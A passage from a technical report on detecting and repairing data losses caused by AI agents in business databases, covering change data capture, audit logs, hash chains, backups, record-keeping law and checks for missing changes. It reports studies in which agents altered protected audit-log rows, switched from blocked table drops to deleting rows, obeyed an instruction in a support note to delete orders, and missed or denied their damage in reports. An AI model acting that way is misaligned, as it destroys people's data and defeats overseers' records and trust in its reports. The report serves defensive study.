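  "source": { "table": "customers", "txId": 556, "ts_ms": 1796464800000 },
  "op": "d",
  "ts_ms": 1796464800040
}
```

The `before` field holds the old row, or as much of it as the log contains. The `after` field is null because the row no longer exists, and `d` stands for delete. The two millisecond timestamps show when the database made the change and when Debezium processed it, here 40 milliseconds later. The event includes the transaction number but not the user or agent responsible.

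Debezium then sends a second message, a tombstone, with the same key (412) and no content. Kafka has an optional feature, log compaction, that saves space by removing older messages and keeping the latest one for each key. The tombstone allows Kafka to remove every message about customer 412, including the delete event and any earlier event that contained the customer's name and address. A company that wants to investigate losses should therefore leave compaction off for that stream or save the events elsewhere.

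### How much of the deleted row survives

The event above contains only a customer number because of PostgreSQL's REPLICA IDENTITY setting, which determines what old values go into the log. According to PostgreSQL's *ALTER TABLE*, the default is to log only the primary key's old values, while FULL logs those of every column. Berglund counts access to a row's previous state as an advantage of reading the log, but in PostgreSQL the full previous state is available only if someone chose FULL before the loss occurred.

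The setting makes a large difference to the merge job:

| What the agent did | Polling | PostgreSQL log, default | PostgreSQL log, FULL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted 32 customers | Nothing | 32 customer numbers | 32 complete records |
| Caused a cascade that deleted 17 invoices | Nothing | 17 invoice numbers | 17 complete invoices |
| Blanked 12 payment terms | 12 blank fields | 12 blank fields | 12 blank fields and the old terms |
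| Did not write the fifth credit note | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

With the default setting, a reviewer can't compare the deleted customers' names and addresses with the surviving records to see which were duplicates. An older event may still hold those details, unless compaction has removed it.

FULL makes the log larger. AWS estimates that it roughly doubles the size of each update's record, and adds more if the table contains very long values. PostgreSQL's *Publication* recommends FULL only as a last resort, mainly because a receiving database may be slow to find the rows it has to change. That concern matters less when the purpose is to find losses. A company can also limit FULL to the tables where it needs the old values, such as customers and invoices.

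The default setting records nothing for deletions from a table without a primary key. If PostgreSQL is set to publish deletions from such a table, it rejects them all. The agent would get an error, but so would a clerk making a legitimate deletion.

### Losses that produce no delete event

Reading the log does not always capture every data change, as Red Hat's guide to the PostgreSQL connector shows. Red Hat's *High level overview of Debezium* therefore goes too far when it says that reading the log ensures "that all data changes are captured."

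The SQL command TRUNCATE empties a whole table. Debezium can report it as a single event that lists no rows, but skips that event by default. An agent that truncated the invoice table would remove 8,000 invoices without producing a single delete event. Debezium also can't report schema changes in PostgreSQL. If an agent dropped the payment terms column, all 1,200 customers would lose their terms and Debezium would report no events.

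Interruptions can hide deletions too. Debezium normally resumes where it stopped, but PostgreSQL eventually discards old parts of its log. If the part it needs is gone, Airbyte, another data-copying product, starts again from scratch, according to its guide *Troubleshooting Postgres Sources*. It then reads the tables as they are now, so a customer deleted during the interruption produces no event. Airbyte suggests reading the log more often or making PostgreSQL keep more of it. Anything deleted before a company first turned on CDC also produces no event.

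Red Hat's guide covers Debezium 2.3.4, while Airbyte already uses version 3.4, so a company should check the defaults in its own version.

### Cascades in MySQL

PostgreSQL logs each row that a cascade deletes, but for years MySQL, another widely used database, did not. InnoDB, the part of MySQL that stores the tables, carried out cascades internally, so the log of changed rows contained only the deletion that started the cascade. For the merge job, the log would have listed the 32 customers but none of the 17 invoices. Oracle, which develops MySQL, acknowledges that CDC systems could miss such changes. Copies of the database that also ran MySQL still deleted the right rows, because each one repeated the cascade.

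Version 9.6, released on 20 January (MySQL, 2026), moved cascades to a part of the software that does write to the log. According to MySQL's *Replication and Foreign Keys*, each invoice deleted by a cascade now has its own event, which comes before the customer's event. However, an administrator can restore the old behaviour with the setting `innodb_native_foreign_keys`, so version 9.6 or later does not guarantee that the events exist. Oracle plans to remove that setting eventually.

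Under the old design, cascades inside InnoDB also could not run triggers, as Oracle explains. The trigger suggested earlier for PostgreSQL, which blocks invoice deletions, would therefore not have stopped the cascade in MySQL. MySQL 9.7 can run triggers during cascades, but the option is off by default.

### Alerts on the stream

The simplest alert counts deletions. Debezium keeps a running total of delete events since it last started, but a useful alert needs separate counts for each table and, if possible, each agent. Because the events don't identify the agent, the software that runs the agent's tools has to supply a label that does. In PostgreSQL, that software can write a short message into the log as part of a transaction, and Debezium can pass the message on with the same transaction number as the deletions.

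Suppose the company normally deletes three customer records a day. If the deletions are independent, the chance of ten or more in a day is about 0.1%, so an alert set at ten would give a false alarm about once every two and a half years. Real deletions tend to come in batches, so false alarms would be more frequent.

The 32 deletions would set off this alert, but so would the correct 30. The company would learn only that a large clean-up took place, which it already knew, and the events for the two genuine customers look like the others. If the agent had deleted only those two on an otherwise ordinary day, the total would have been five. By the same calculation, five or more deletions occur on almost one day in five, so no sensible limit would catch them. Counting is therefore a poor way to detect a few lost rows, though it is good for detecting a wiped table if the agent uses DELETE and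 not TRUNCATE.

Comparing the count with a number declared for the task works better. If a clerk declares 30 deletions, the 31st can raise an alert. As with a trigger that keeps a running total, the alert may come after the two genuine customers have already been deleted. If the agent deleted all 32 customers in one transaction, Debezium would report nothing until the database had saved every deletion. If the declared total were five credit notes and the agent created only four, the comparison would also reveal the missing one, but only after the job ended, because a count of four is normal while the agent is still working.

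The invoices provide a much better alert because, as in the diff, a single deleted invoice is enough to reveal a mistake. If the agent deletes the customers one at a time, each in its own transaction, the transaction numbers also show which deletions were wrong, because a customer shares a number with the invoices deleted in its cascade, and the 30 duplicates had no invoices left to delete. A program that paused the agent at the first deleted invoice could save the second genuine customer. None of this would work on MySQL before version 9.6, or for a customer who had no invoices.

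If the log contains old values, the program can also easily detect blanked fields by looking for updates that change `payment_terms` from a value to null. Under the default setting, it would have to keep its own copy of each customer's last known terms and compare every update with that. Either method would find all twelve blanked terms. False alerts should be rare, because customers seldom go from having payment terms to having none.

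### Delay, and copies that lose the same rows

Red Hat says Debezium's delay for PostgreSQL and MySQL is usually in the range of milliseconds. With polling, the delay can be as long as the interval between queries, which is an hour in one of Confluent's examples. A stopped connector is a bigger problem than a slow one because it reports no deletions, so it looks the same as a working connector on a day when nothing is deleted. Debezium can send regular heartbeat messages to show that it is still running, but they are off by default.

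Because the delay is short, the copies also lose deleted data quickly. PostgreSQL sends deletions to copies by default. *How to Handle Debezium Tombstone Events in Streaming SQL*, from the streaming database company RisingWave, describes how one delete event removes a row from every saved query result that uses the table. A few seconds after the merge job, the company's reports could therefore be missing the same two customers as its main database, and an employee who compared the two would find that they agreed.

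CDC that misses some changes can accidentally preserve the evidence. A copy updated by polling never receives the deletions, so it still has both customers. Before MySQL 9.6, a copy in another kind of database could keep the 17 invoices after their customers were deleted. Oracle rightly treats such mismatches as faults because they make reports wrong, but they also leave a discrepancy that a clerk could notice.

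A company can keep a copy like this deliberately. PostgreSQL lets an administrator exclude deletions from the changes it sends, and RavenDB's *CDC Sink for PostgreSQL* describes a setting that discards delete events for some tables. The copy would still hold the records of all 32 deleted customers, with their names, addresses and payment terms. It would also hold the records of every customer the company had deleted for good reason, making it unsuitable for ordinary reports. Someone would have to remove by hand any personal data the company was obliged to erase.

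## What has to be kept for a loss to be traced and undone?

To trace and undo the losses in the merge job, the company needs a record of which job changed the lost rows and the old versions of those rows. It has to store both where the agent can't change or delete them, and keep them until someone notices the loss, which may take months.

### Three records of the same job

The software that runs the agent's tools can log every call, along with the user's request and the agent's messages. The database can keep an audit log that records the account, time and table for each change, and also the old and new values if the log is well configured. It can also keep history tables, which store a full copy of every old version of a row and the period when that version was current.

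In the merge job, the log of tool calls would contain the request for five credit notes and the agent's 32 requests to delete a customer, but not the 17 deleted invoices, because the cascade removed those without a call. An audit log of individual rows would contain all 293 changes, including the invoices. Some audit logs store only the text of each statement, so an entry such as `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 412` would not show the customer's name or the cascade. The history tables would contain 289 old versions, 49 from deleted rows and 240 from updated ones. The four new credit notes have no old version.

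| Question | Log of tool calls | Database audit log | History tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the company ask for? | Yes | No | No |
| What did the agent try to do? | Yes | Only what reached the database | No |
| Which rows changed, including by cascade? | No | Yes, if it covers rows | Yes, except new rows |
| Which account made the change? | Only for the agent's own calls | Yes | Only if someone adds a column for it |
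| What did the record contain on 1 March? | No | Yes, by working back through the changes | Yes, with one query |

History tables make the repair easy. Suppose customers 412 and 877 are the two deleted by mistake, and the merge was job 58. This statement puts them back:

```sql
INSERT INTO customers (id, name, email, phone, payment_terms)
SELECT id, name, email, phone, payment_terms
FROM customers_history
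WHERE id IN (412, 877) AND ended_by_job = 58;
```

A similar statement restores the 17 invoices, but it has to run second because of the foreign key. A third fills in the 12 blank payment terms, and the 30 correct merges stay as they are.

MariaDB and Microsoft's SQL Server can maintain history tables automatically. In other databases, developers usually write triggers that copy the old row before each change. By default, cascades in MySQL don't run triggers, so a history table built this way would be missing the 17 invoices.

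A simpler method is the soft delete, in which the agent fills in a `deleted_at` column and the row stays in the table. No cascade runs, so the invoices stay too. But every report and program has to exclude the marked rows, and one that doesn't will count the 30 duplicates as customers. A soft delete also doesn't preserve overwritten values such as the payment terms.

### Agents that share an account

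Business software often connects to its database through a single service account. If the merge agent, a support agent and the nightly billing program all connect as `crm_service`, the audit log records every change under `crm_service`. A clerk could match the times of the changes with the log of tool calls, but would be guessing when several agents are active at once.

Giving each agent its own account solves most of this and lets the company limit each agent's permissions separately. The tool software can also number every job and attach the number to each transaction, so that a trigger can copy it into the audit log and the history tables. The software should supply the number because a language model might copy it wrongly. With the same number in all three records, a clerk who notices that an invoice is missing can trace the deleted row to job 58, and then to the request and the person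 who made it.

### Storage the agent can't change

An agent may delete the log itself. Kaya and colleagues put an audit log in their test databases, and in one task they told the agent to free some space because the disk was 95% full. With default permissions, agents removed or altered protected rows of the audit log in 53 of 324 runs. These changes need not have been attempts to hide anything, since a log is an obvious thing to delete when disk space is short.

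The first protection is to deny the agent's account permission to change the log and have a trigger write the entries with the permissions of the trigger's owner. This isn't enough if the agent connects as an administrator, who can disable the trigger. An administrator can also switch off MySQL's own log of changes for a session, as the researchers did while loading their test data.

A copy on another system is safer, as long as the account that sends entries can add new ones but can't change or delete old ones. Write-once storage enforces this by blocking changes and deletions until a set date. The same separation matters for backups. PocketOS lost its backups along with the volume that held them.

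### Numbered entries and hash chains

A protected log can still lose entries, for example if the connection fails while the database is sending them. Numbering the entries consecutively makes a loss in the middle visible, because a log that jumps from 56 to 58 is missing an entry. The program that writes the log has to assign the numbers itself. An ordinary PostgreSQL sequence also skips a number when a transaction fails, so a reader couldn't tell a harmless gap from a lost entry. Numbering doesn't reveal entries lost from the end of the log. If the last ten of 293 entries disappear, the rest still run from 1 to 283 without a gap.

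A hash chain makes tampering harder. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same code. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the pieces together. If someone deletes entry 57, a program that checks the chain will calculate the hash of entry 58 from h₅₆ instead of h₅₇, and the result won't match the stored one.

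Anyone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate every later hash. To detect this, the company can send the latest hash and entry number to a separate system every hour. A rewritten or shortened log will then not match the saved values, unless the changes affect only entries written since the last hash was sent.

Sequence numbers and hashes protect only entries that were written to the log. If deletions went unrecorded because a trigger was disabled, the chain is still unbroken. Counting the rows in each table can reveal this problem. If the number of invoices falls from 8,000 to 7,983 and the log contains no deletions, the log is incomplete.

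### What the law requires for deletions

Few rules require a company to be able to restore a deleted record. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which applies to firms that trade securities, comes closest to what the merge job needs. As published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, the rule gives these firms two ways to keep electronic records. They can either store the records only in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, with enough information that it "will permit re-creation of the original record if it is modified or deleted". The SEC says the second option lets many firms keep using their ordinary business systems.

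The rule also requires the system to check automatically that its storage processes are complete and accurate, and to have a backup system or other redundancy. Where applicable, the audit trail must identify the "individual" who made the change. If several agents share an account, the firm would need something like a job number to find the person responsible.

The US Food and Drug Administration's rules for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, also cover deletions. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems* requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that independently record when operators create, modify or delete records. Companies must keep the trail at least as long as the records, and "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information". A log showing only that someone changed the payment terms at 10:15 would not meet this last requirement if the old terms were gone.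 Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering body ISPE, calls it one of the most under-implemented requirements for such systems, because many teams think logging who changed what, and when, is enough.

India's rule covers far more companies. It requires every company that keeps its accounts in software to use a product that records each transaction and logs each change with its date, according to the text in *Manner of Books of Account to be Kept in Electronic Mode*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI). The product must not let anyone disable the log. After two postponements, the rule took effect for financial years beginning on or after 1 April 2023. According to ICAI training material, a company's auditors must also report whether the log ran all year, whether anyone tampered with it and whether the company preserved it.

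The quoted rule does not mention old values or who made a change. It covers only books of account, so it would apply to the merge job's invoices and credit notes but perhaps not to a customer's telephone number. *Audit Trail*, an article in the institute's journal, describes a more detailed log that records who changed which fields and when, including deletions.

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, not the records they change. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It doesn't require keeping the old value of a record that the system changes or deletes, so a log of tool calls might satisfy it without including the 17 invoices. Merging customer records is also unlikely to count as high-risk, unlike screening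 job applicants.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as data protection law, provide otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for companies that supply the systems. If an agent deleted a customer's record in January and an accountant noticed in December, a company that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have the log of the deletion.

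These duties do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The technical standards for high-risk systems are late too. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had been published, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

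| Rule | Who must comply | What it requires for a deletion | Must the old record be recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US securities firms | Full audit trail, or storage that prevents deletion | Yes |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Users of electronic records regulated by the FDA | Time-stamped entry | Earlier information must stay visible |
| India's edit-log rule | Companies that use accounting software | Dated entry in a log nobody can disable | Not stated |
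| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Suppliers of high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Nothing specific | No |

### When a customer asks for erasure

Keeping everything forever can also be illegal. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company to erase their personal data on any of six grounds, for example that the company no longer needs it. The regulation makes five exceptions, including one for data the company is legally obliged to keep. A company may therefore have to erase a former customer's telephone number while keeping the invoices for the tax authorities. Deleting the number from the customer table may leave copies in the history table, the audit log and the backups.

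Many organisations struggle to delete personal data from backups. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities surveyed 764 organisations for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), the EDPB's report, lists deletion from backups as one of seven recurring problems. The law requires erasure "without undue delay", but companies do not yet have a clear number of days to aim for with backups. The EDPB suggests that it or the authorities may publish guidance on this.

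The company can set how long it keeps each kind of copy and extend its erasure procedure to the history tables and the old values in the log. It should also keep a list of erased customer numbers outside the backups. Otherwise, restoring last month's backup would bring back the records of everyone who had asked for erasure since. The log still needs an entry that links each erasure to a request, because a lawful erasure looks the same as a silent deletion in the customer table.

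Hash chains make erasure harder, because removing an old value from the log breaks the chain. Blockchains, which are shared ledgers built on such chains, have the same problem. The board completed its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) in July. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* reports that the draft discussed encrypting the data or storing only salted or keyed hashes of it. For an audit log, the company would keep the customer's details in an ordinary table and put only a keyed hash of them in the chain. It could then erase the details and the key without breaking the chain. A plain hash of a telephone number would offer little protection, because a computer could try every possible number until one matched.

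It isn't settled whether the leftover hash still counts as personal data. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises the final guidelines for including too little on when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous.

### What backups recovered in tests

Kaya and colleagues measured how much a database can recover after a mistake. In one part of the study, a script applied up to 21 mistakes to each of four relational databases without any AI model. The mistakes included dropping a table, deleting every row and running a staging cleanup on production. The researchers marked every 50th row of the live data as protected, then checked which of these rows were still lost or altered after they had tried the database's own recovery methods:

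| Database | Mistakes that caused permanent loss with no preparation | The same, with the minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

By default, none of the four databases could undo a change once it had been saved. The minimum backup for each came from its vendor's instructions. For PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, it was a full copy plus a log of every later change, so an administrator could restore the copy and replay the log up to the moment before the mistake. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't archive this log and MariaDB doesn't keep one. For SQLite, the backup was only a copy of the file, so a company that restored it would lose everything entered since the copy was made.

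The zeros show that the instructions work, but they don't predict how often a company would get everything back, because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake and nobody did any legitimate work in between. The MySQL and MariaDB backups covered only the application's data, so an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore.

A full restore would be a poor way to repair the merge job because it would also undo the 30 correct merges, the 210 repointed invoices, the four credit notes and everything the clerks had done since. It is better to restore the backup to a separate copy of the database and copy back only the two customers, their 17 invoices and the 12 payment terms.

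### Snapshots, undo commands and permissions

The other part of the study used live agents in 9,468 trials on nine database systems. Their tasks included tidying a database, freeing disk space and resetting staging. The main comparison covers 432 runs per system under each set of permissions. The least-privilege account followed the vendor's advice where there was any, and generally withheld commands that remove whole tables while still allowing the agent to change data. These are the results for six of the systems:

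| System | Runs with a loss, default permissions | Still lost after recovery | Original rows still lost, default permissions | Original rows still lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 | 15 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 | 29 |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 | 0 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 | 0 |

Cassandra lost nothing permanently under default permissions because it automatically takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. ClickHouse has a command that restores a dropped table, but by default it works for only 480 seconds after the drop. Neither feature would have restored the two customer records lost in the merge job, because neither covers deleting individual rows.

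Across all nine systems, 392 runs with default permissions ended in permanent loss. In 215 of those runs, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table, which was in the same database as the original and accessible to the agent. The columns for original rows exclude these 215 runs.

Least privilege worked where it blocked the command that caused the damage. Most losses on Valkey came from commands that empty a whole database, and most on Kafka came from deleting records or whole topics (streams of messages). Blocking these commands prevented the loss of original rows. Least privilege made no difference on PostgreSQL, because the account could still delete rows. In six of 36 runs of the free-space task there, the database blocked the agent's attempt to empty or drop a table, and the agent then deleted rows from the same table instead. Under default permissions, 11 of PostgreSQL's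 21 losses happened because the agent followed an instruction in a support note to delete cancelled orders.

The merge agent needs permission to delete customers, so least privilege wouldn't have protected the two genuine ones. It could have stopped the agent from deleting invoices directly, but a PostgreSQL cascade deletes them even if the agent lacks permission to do so. With soft deletes, the company could withhold delete permission altogether.

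A filter that rejects dangerous-looking statements did better than least privilege against some of the scripted mistakes. The filter stopped six of the 12 mass deletions and all six mass updates, while least privilege stopped three of the deletions and none of the updates. But the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week. Neither measure stopped the cleanup meant for staging from running on production, because an ordinary deletion looks the same in both environments.

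The agents' reports were of limited use for finding out what to restore. Agents caused damage in 739 of the main runs, and in at least 149 of these (20%) they left no usable account of it. Most of those 149 runs ended without a report because the agent had used up its 15 turns. In at least 26 of the 616 reports written after damage, the agent missed or denied the change. A log of tool calls would still show what an agent did before it ran out of turns.

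These rates come from four small open-weight models running on one laptop, so they don't predict how often a leading commercial model would cause such damage. How each database recovers data does not depend on the model. For Cassandra and ClickHouse, however, the researchers added the recovery test after seeing their first results, and ran it only seconds after replaying the agent's commands. A company that noticed a dropped ClickHouse table an hour later would normally be unable to recover it.

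The study probably also misses many small omissions. With one row in 50 protected, an agent that deleted two customers at random would have a 4% chance of deleting a protected one. In 612 runs, the agent had to repair a failing report. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that in 19 of these runs it had deleted live orders without touching a protected row.

### Noticing too late

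A loss is recoverable only while the old data exists. If a company keeps daily backups for 30 days and notices the two missing customers 20 days after the merge, it can copy them from a backup made before the merge. By day 40, every remaining backup dates from after the merge and is missing the same two customers. A test restore would still succeed, even though those records are gone.

The length of time that suits a deleted database can therefore be far too short for a few missing rows. Suppose, for illustration, that someone is equally likely to notice the missing customers on any day, and that it takes 60 days on average. If the old data lasts W days, the chance that someone notices in time is 1 − e^(−W/60):

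| How long the old data lasts | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|
| 480 seconds | 0.01% |
| 7 days | 11% |
| 30 days | 39% |
| 90 days | 78% |
| 1 year | 99.8% |

Repairs also get harder over time, even while the data still exists. After two months, a clerk may have created a new record for one of the deleted customers, so restoring the old one would create a duplicate. Another clerk may have agreed new payment terms with some of the twelve customers, and a careless restore would overwrite them with the old terms. Once the last copy has expired, the company has to reconstruct what it can from emails, bank statements and the customers' own paperwork.

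History tables take less storage than daily backups to cover a whole year. A full copy of the customers and invoices before the merge has 9,200 rows, so a year of daily copies would hold about 3.4 million rows, nearly all repeats. The history tables grow only when a row is changed or deleted, and the merge job would add 289 rows.

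## How can a change that should have been made, and was not, be found?

To find a missing change, someone has to start with outside evidence that it was due, such as a returned parcel or a bank payment, and then look for the matching entry in the records. Auditors already work this way. For an agent's job, someone other than the agent can list the expected changes beforehand, and a program can then compare the list with the database. This comparison exposes the missing fifth credit note. Without outside evidence, nobody can check whether the records are complete.

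### Working from the documents to the ledger

Auditors can compare a ledger with its source documents, such as orders and delivery notes, in either direction. In vouching, they start from a ledger entry and look for the document behind it, which tests whether the recorded transaction is real, according to Becker's *Vouching Definition*. In tracing, they start from a document and look for the ledger entry. AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* recommends tracing for checking that no material transaction is missing from the accounts.

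Each direction tests a different claim that a company makes when it publishes its accounts. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US public companies, calls these claims "existence or occurrence" and "completeness". An auditor who vouches every entry in a ledger learns a lot about whether the recorded items are real, but nothing about whether any are missing. *AS 2315*, another PCAOB standard, warns that auditors can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. It suggests starting from shipping documents to find unrecorded sales, and from later payments to find unrecorded purchases.

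In the merge job, suppose the company owes five credit notes because it charged five customers for goods that they sent back. The warehouse logged each return when it arrived:

| Customer | Value of returned goods | Credit note on file |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | $120 | $120 |
| 305 | $45 | $45 |
| 529 | $300 | $300 |
| 764 | $80 | None |
| 1041 | $210 | $210 |

A clerk who traces the five returns to their credit notes will find that customer 764 has no credit note. Vouching the four credit notes back to the returns will not reveal this, because each one has a return behind it.

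Auditors also write to customers to confirm what they owe. If the company wrote to all 1,168 customers on file, customer 764 could reply that its balance was $80 too high. The two customers deleted by mistake would not get a letter, because their addresses would no longer be on file. But if one of them later paid an old invoice, the bank statement would show a payment from a customer with no account.

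### Counts, totals and gaps in the numbering

Matching every document takes time, so bookkeepers also compare totals before and after processing. Companies did this long before AI. *Document and Accounting Controls* (1963), an IBM manual, lists one aim of such checks as ensuring that "all authorized data is included and processed".

*Types of Controls and Scope* uses a payroll to illustrate three kinds of total. A record count compares the number of time cards with the number of payroll records. A financial total, also called a control total, compares sums of money. A hash total adds up numbers whose sum has no meaning, such as social security numbers. It is unrelated to the hash functions that protect a log.

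For the five returns, the record count is 5, the control total is $755 and the hash total of the customer numbers is 2,757. This is how the totals respond to four different mistakes:

| What the agent wrote | Count | Control total | Hash total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four notes, with none for customer 764 | 4 | $675 | 1,993 |
| Two $120 notes for customer 118 and none for 764 | 5 | $795 | 2,111 |
| Customer 764's $80 note on customer 305's account | 5 | $755 | 2,298 |
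| Notes for customers 304 and 765 instead of 305 and 764 | 5 | $755 | 2,757 |

With the original mistake, all three totals are wrong, and the hash total is short by 764, the number of the customer without a note. In the next row, the count is correct despite the duplicate because the extra note makes up for the missing one. In the last row, two errors cancel out and all three totals agree, although two customers have received nothing. Only a line-by-line comparison would find those customers.

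The totals have to come from the original documents. DOJ OIG, the US Justice Department's internal watchdog, describes a control sheet that accompanies each batch and lists the number of documents, a control total and who submitted the batch. If the agent calculated the totals from its own four notes, it would get 4 and $675, and both would match the database.

Comparing totals can also help check whether anything disappeared between two stages of a job. Achievable, which publishes exam guides, calls these run-to-run totals. The merge should not change the total value of the invoices, so if it falls from $4,000,000 to $3,991,500, someone can look for $8,500 of missing invoices. But if a clerk entered a new $8,500 invoice during the job, the totals would match despite the missing invoices.

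Gaps in a numbered series also reveal missing documents:

missing documents = highest number − lowest number + 1 − documents on file

If the company's invoices run from 1 to 8,000 and it has 7,983 of them, 17 are missing. The formula finds all 17 as long as the first and last invoices are still there. It does not find the missing credit note, because the four notes are numbered 1 to 4 and the fifth never received a number. A number exposes an omission only if someone assigns it when the event happens. If the warehouse numbers the five returns on arrival and each credit note includes its return number, the notes will list returns 1, 2, 3 and 5, which shows that return 4 has no credit note.

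### Bank and supplier statements

A missing change may be found through a record of the same event kept by someone outside the company. *Internal control objectives*, a guide from the accounting software company Sage Intacct, explains that when a transaction never entered the system, "system-based reports won't help you find the missing item". It recommends comparing the records with a bank statement, a supplier's statement or another system.

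Michelle, the business owner in the bookkeeping problem described earlier, forgot to record $115 of bank charges. If that were her only mistake, her records would show $115 more in the bank than the statement did. If she had also forgotten a $115 payment from a customer, the two balances would agree even though two entries were missing. She would have to match the individual lines in her records with those on the statement to find them. Some unmatched lines are harmless, such as a payment that she recorded on 30 November and the bank processed on 2 December.

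A bank statement records only movements of money, so it can't reveal an unpaid bill or a missing credit note. A supplier's statement can reveal the unpaid bill. If the supplier lists invoices for $200, $350 and $90 and the ledger contains only the first two, the company has left out the $90 invoice. An auditing textbook from McGraw Hill suggests also contacting suppliers to whom the company apparently owes little or nothing. A missing invoice could be the reason the balance is so low.

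### Fixing the expected changes before the agent starts

Agents most need this kind of check on jobs with several steps. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, tested ten combinations of models and agent software. Once agents had the evidence they needed, they usually carried out a single action reliably but sometimes left workflows with several actions unfinished.

*Beyond Approved Actions* describes a system, EffectMatch, that compares an agent's changes with a list fixed in advance. The business application supplies the list, A. EffectMatch then runs the agent's operation in a transaction that it can still cancel, and records the actual changes, E. Both lists keep duplicates, so two identical credit notes count as two changes. The comparison is a subtraction in each direction:

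- missing changes = A − E
- unrequested changes = E − A

EffectMatch saves the work only if both results are empty. For the credit notes, A has five entries and E has four, so A − E contains the $80 note for customer 764.

As with totals, the level of detail matters. The simplest comparison in EffectMatch covers only the type of change, the table and the number of writes, so it would accept five credit notes on the wrong accounts. A stricter version also compares the individual records and their values.

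For the whole merge job, A would contain the 275 changes of a correct diff. Everything else must stay as it was, including 1,140 customers and 7,790 invoices. Different sources expose the agent's different mistakes:

| Mistake | Independent source | What the comparison finds |
|---|---|---|
| Missing credit note | The warehouse's list of five returns | No note for customer 764 |
| Two deleted customers | The old customer list, minus 30 duplicates that a clerk approved | Two customers with no record |
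| 17 deleted invoices | The old invoice list | 17 numbers with no invoice |
| 12 blank payment terms | Signed contracts | 12 agreed terms that are not on file |
| Invented tax number | The customer's registration form | A number with no document behind it |

A clerk would find the omissions by tracing and the tax number by vouching. The comparison also needs the list of approved merges. If customer 529 had been a duplicate, its credit note would now be under the surviving customer's number, and a program without that list would wrongly report the note as missing.

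A company that leaves the agent to find the duplicates can still specify in advance what it knows, such as the five credit notes and the rule that no invoice may disappear.

### How well the comparison works in tests

EffectMatch was tested by planting faults in three database tasks and 12 business tasks, whose correct results had first been worked out from the requests, the starting data and the business rules. Without EffectMatch, the software saved the wrong result in all nine database runs with a missing row and all 36 business runs with an omitted write. EffectMatch stopped all 45 of these runs. Cancelling the work whenever a tool reported an error did not help in the 36 business runs.

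On a larger set of 206 tasks, the target was the saved result of an earlier correct run. The researchers left out a write in 618 runs:

| Method | Wrong results saved after an omission | Correct runs saved |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 354 of 618 | 618 of 618 |
| Cancel after any tool error | 138 of 618 | 597 of 618 |
| EffectMatch | 0 of 618 | 618 of 618 |

In the other 264 runs, the omission did not change the final data, so there was no loss to prevent. In a separate timing test, the check added about a millisecond to a typical task.

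The zero is less impressive than it looks because the researchers planted every fault and already knew the right answer. They also did 108 runs with live agents, 54 of them with EffectMatch, but the agents produced the correct result every time, so there were no real omissions to catch. The experiment is strong evidence that a program can find a missing change when it has a correct list, but it did not measure how often a company would get the list right.

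An AI model can't simply take over the comparison. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) took 200 correct executions of written procedures and made six faulty versions of each, including one with a required step missing. They gave GPT-5.4 the steps that applied to each case, along with the response or a record of what had happened, and asked for a verdict. It wrongly passed 157 of the 200 cases with a missing step and 185 of the 200 with steps in the wrong order. Those two faults account for nearly all its misses.

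A program that matched expected steps with observed steps one by one caught all 1,200 faults, but the researchers made the task easier by supplying accurate lists of both. When GPT-4o had to extract the observed steps from text, the method still scored 100% on detecting faults and 91.6% on naming the right kind. The remaining problems included false alarms caused by steps that GPT-4o had added. Fox and colleagues' results on medical notes also support checking items one by one, because their judges did better when they answered separately for each fact.

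*ContractEval* adapts conformance checking, which compares a log of events with a model of the intended process (*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, 2025). A run conforms if it includes every required operation and no forbidden one (*Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison*, 2026). Checking runs this way can reveal omissions that do not show in the final result. For example, *AgentLTL* (2026) describes two runs in which an agent gave the same correct answer to a question about code, but looked nothing up in one of them.

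### Checking the database, not the requests

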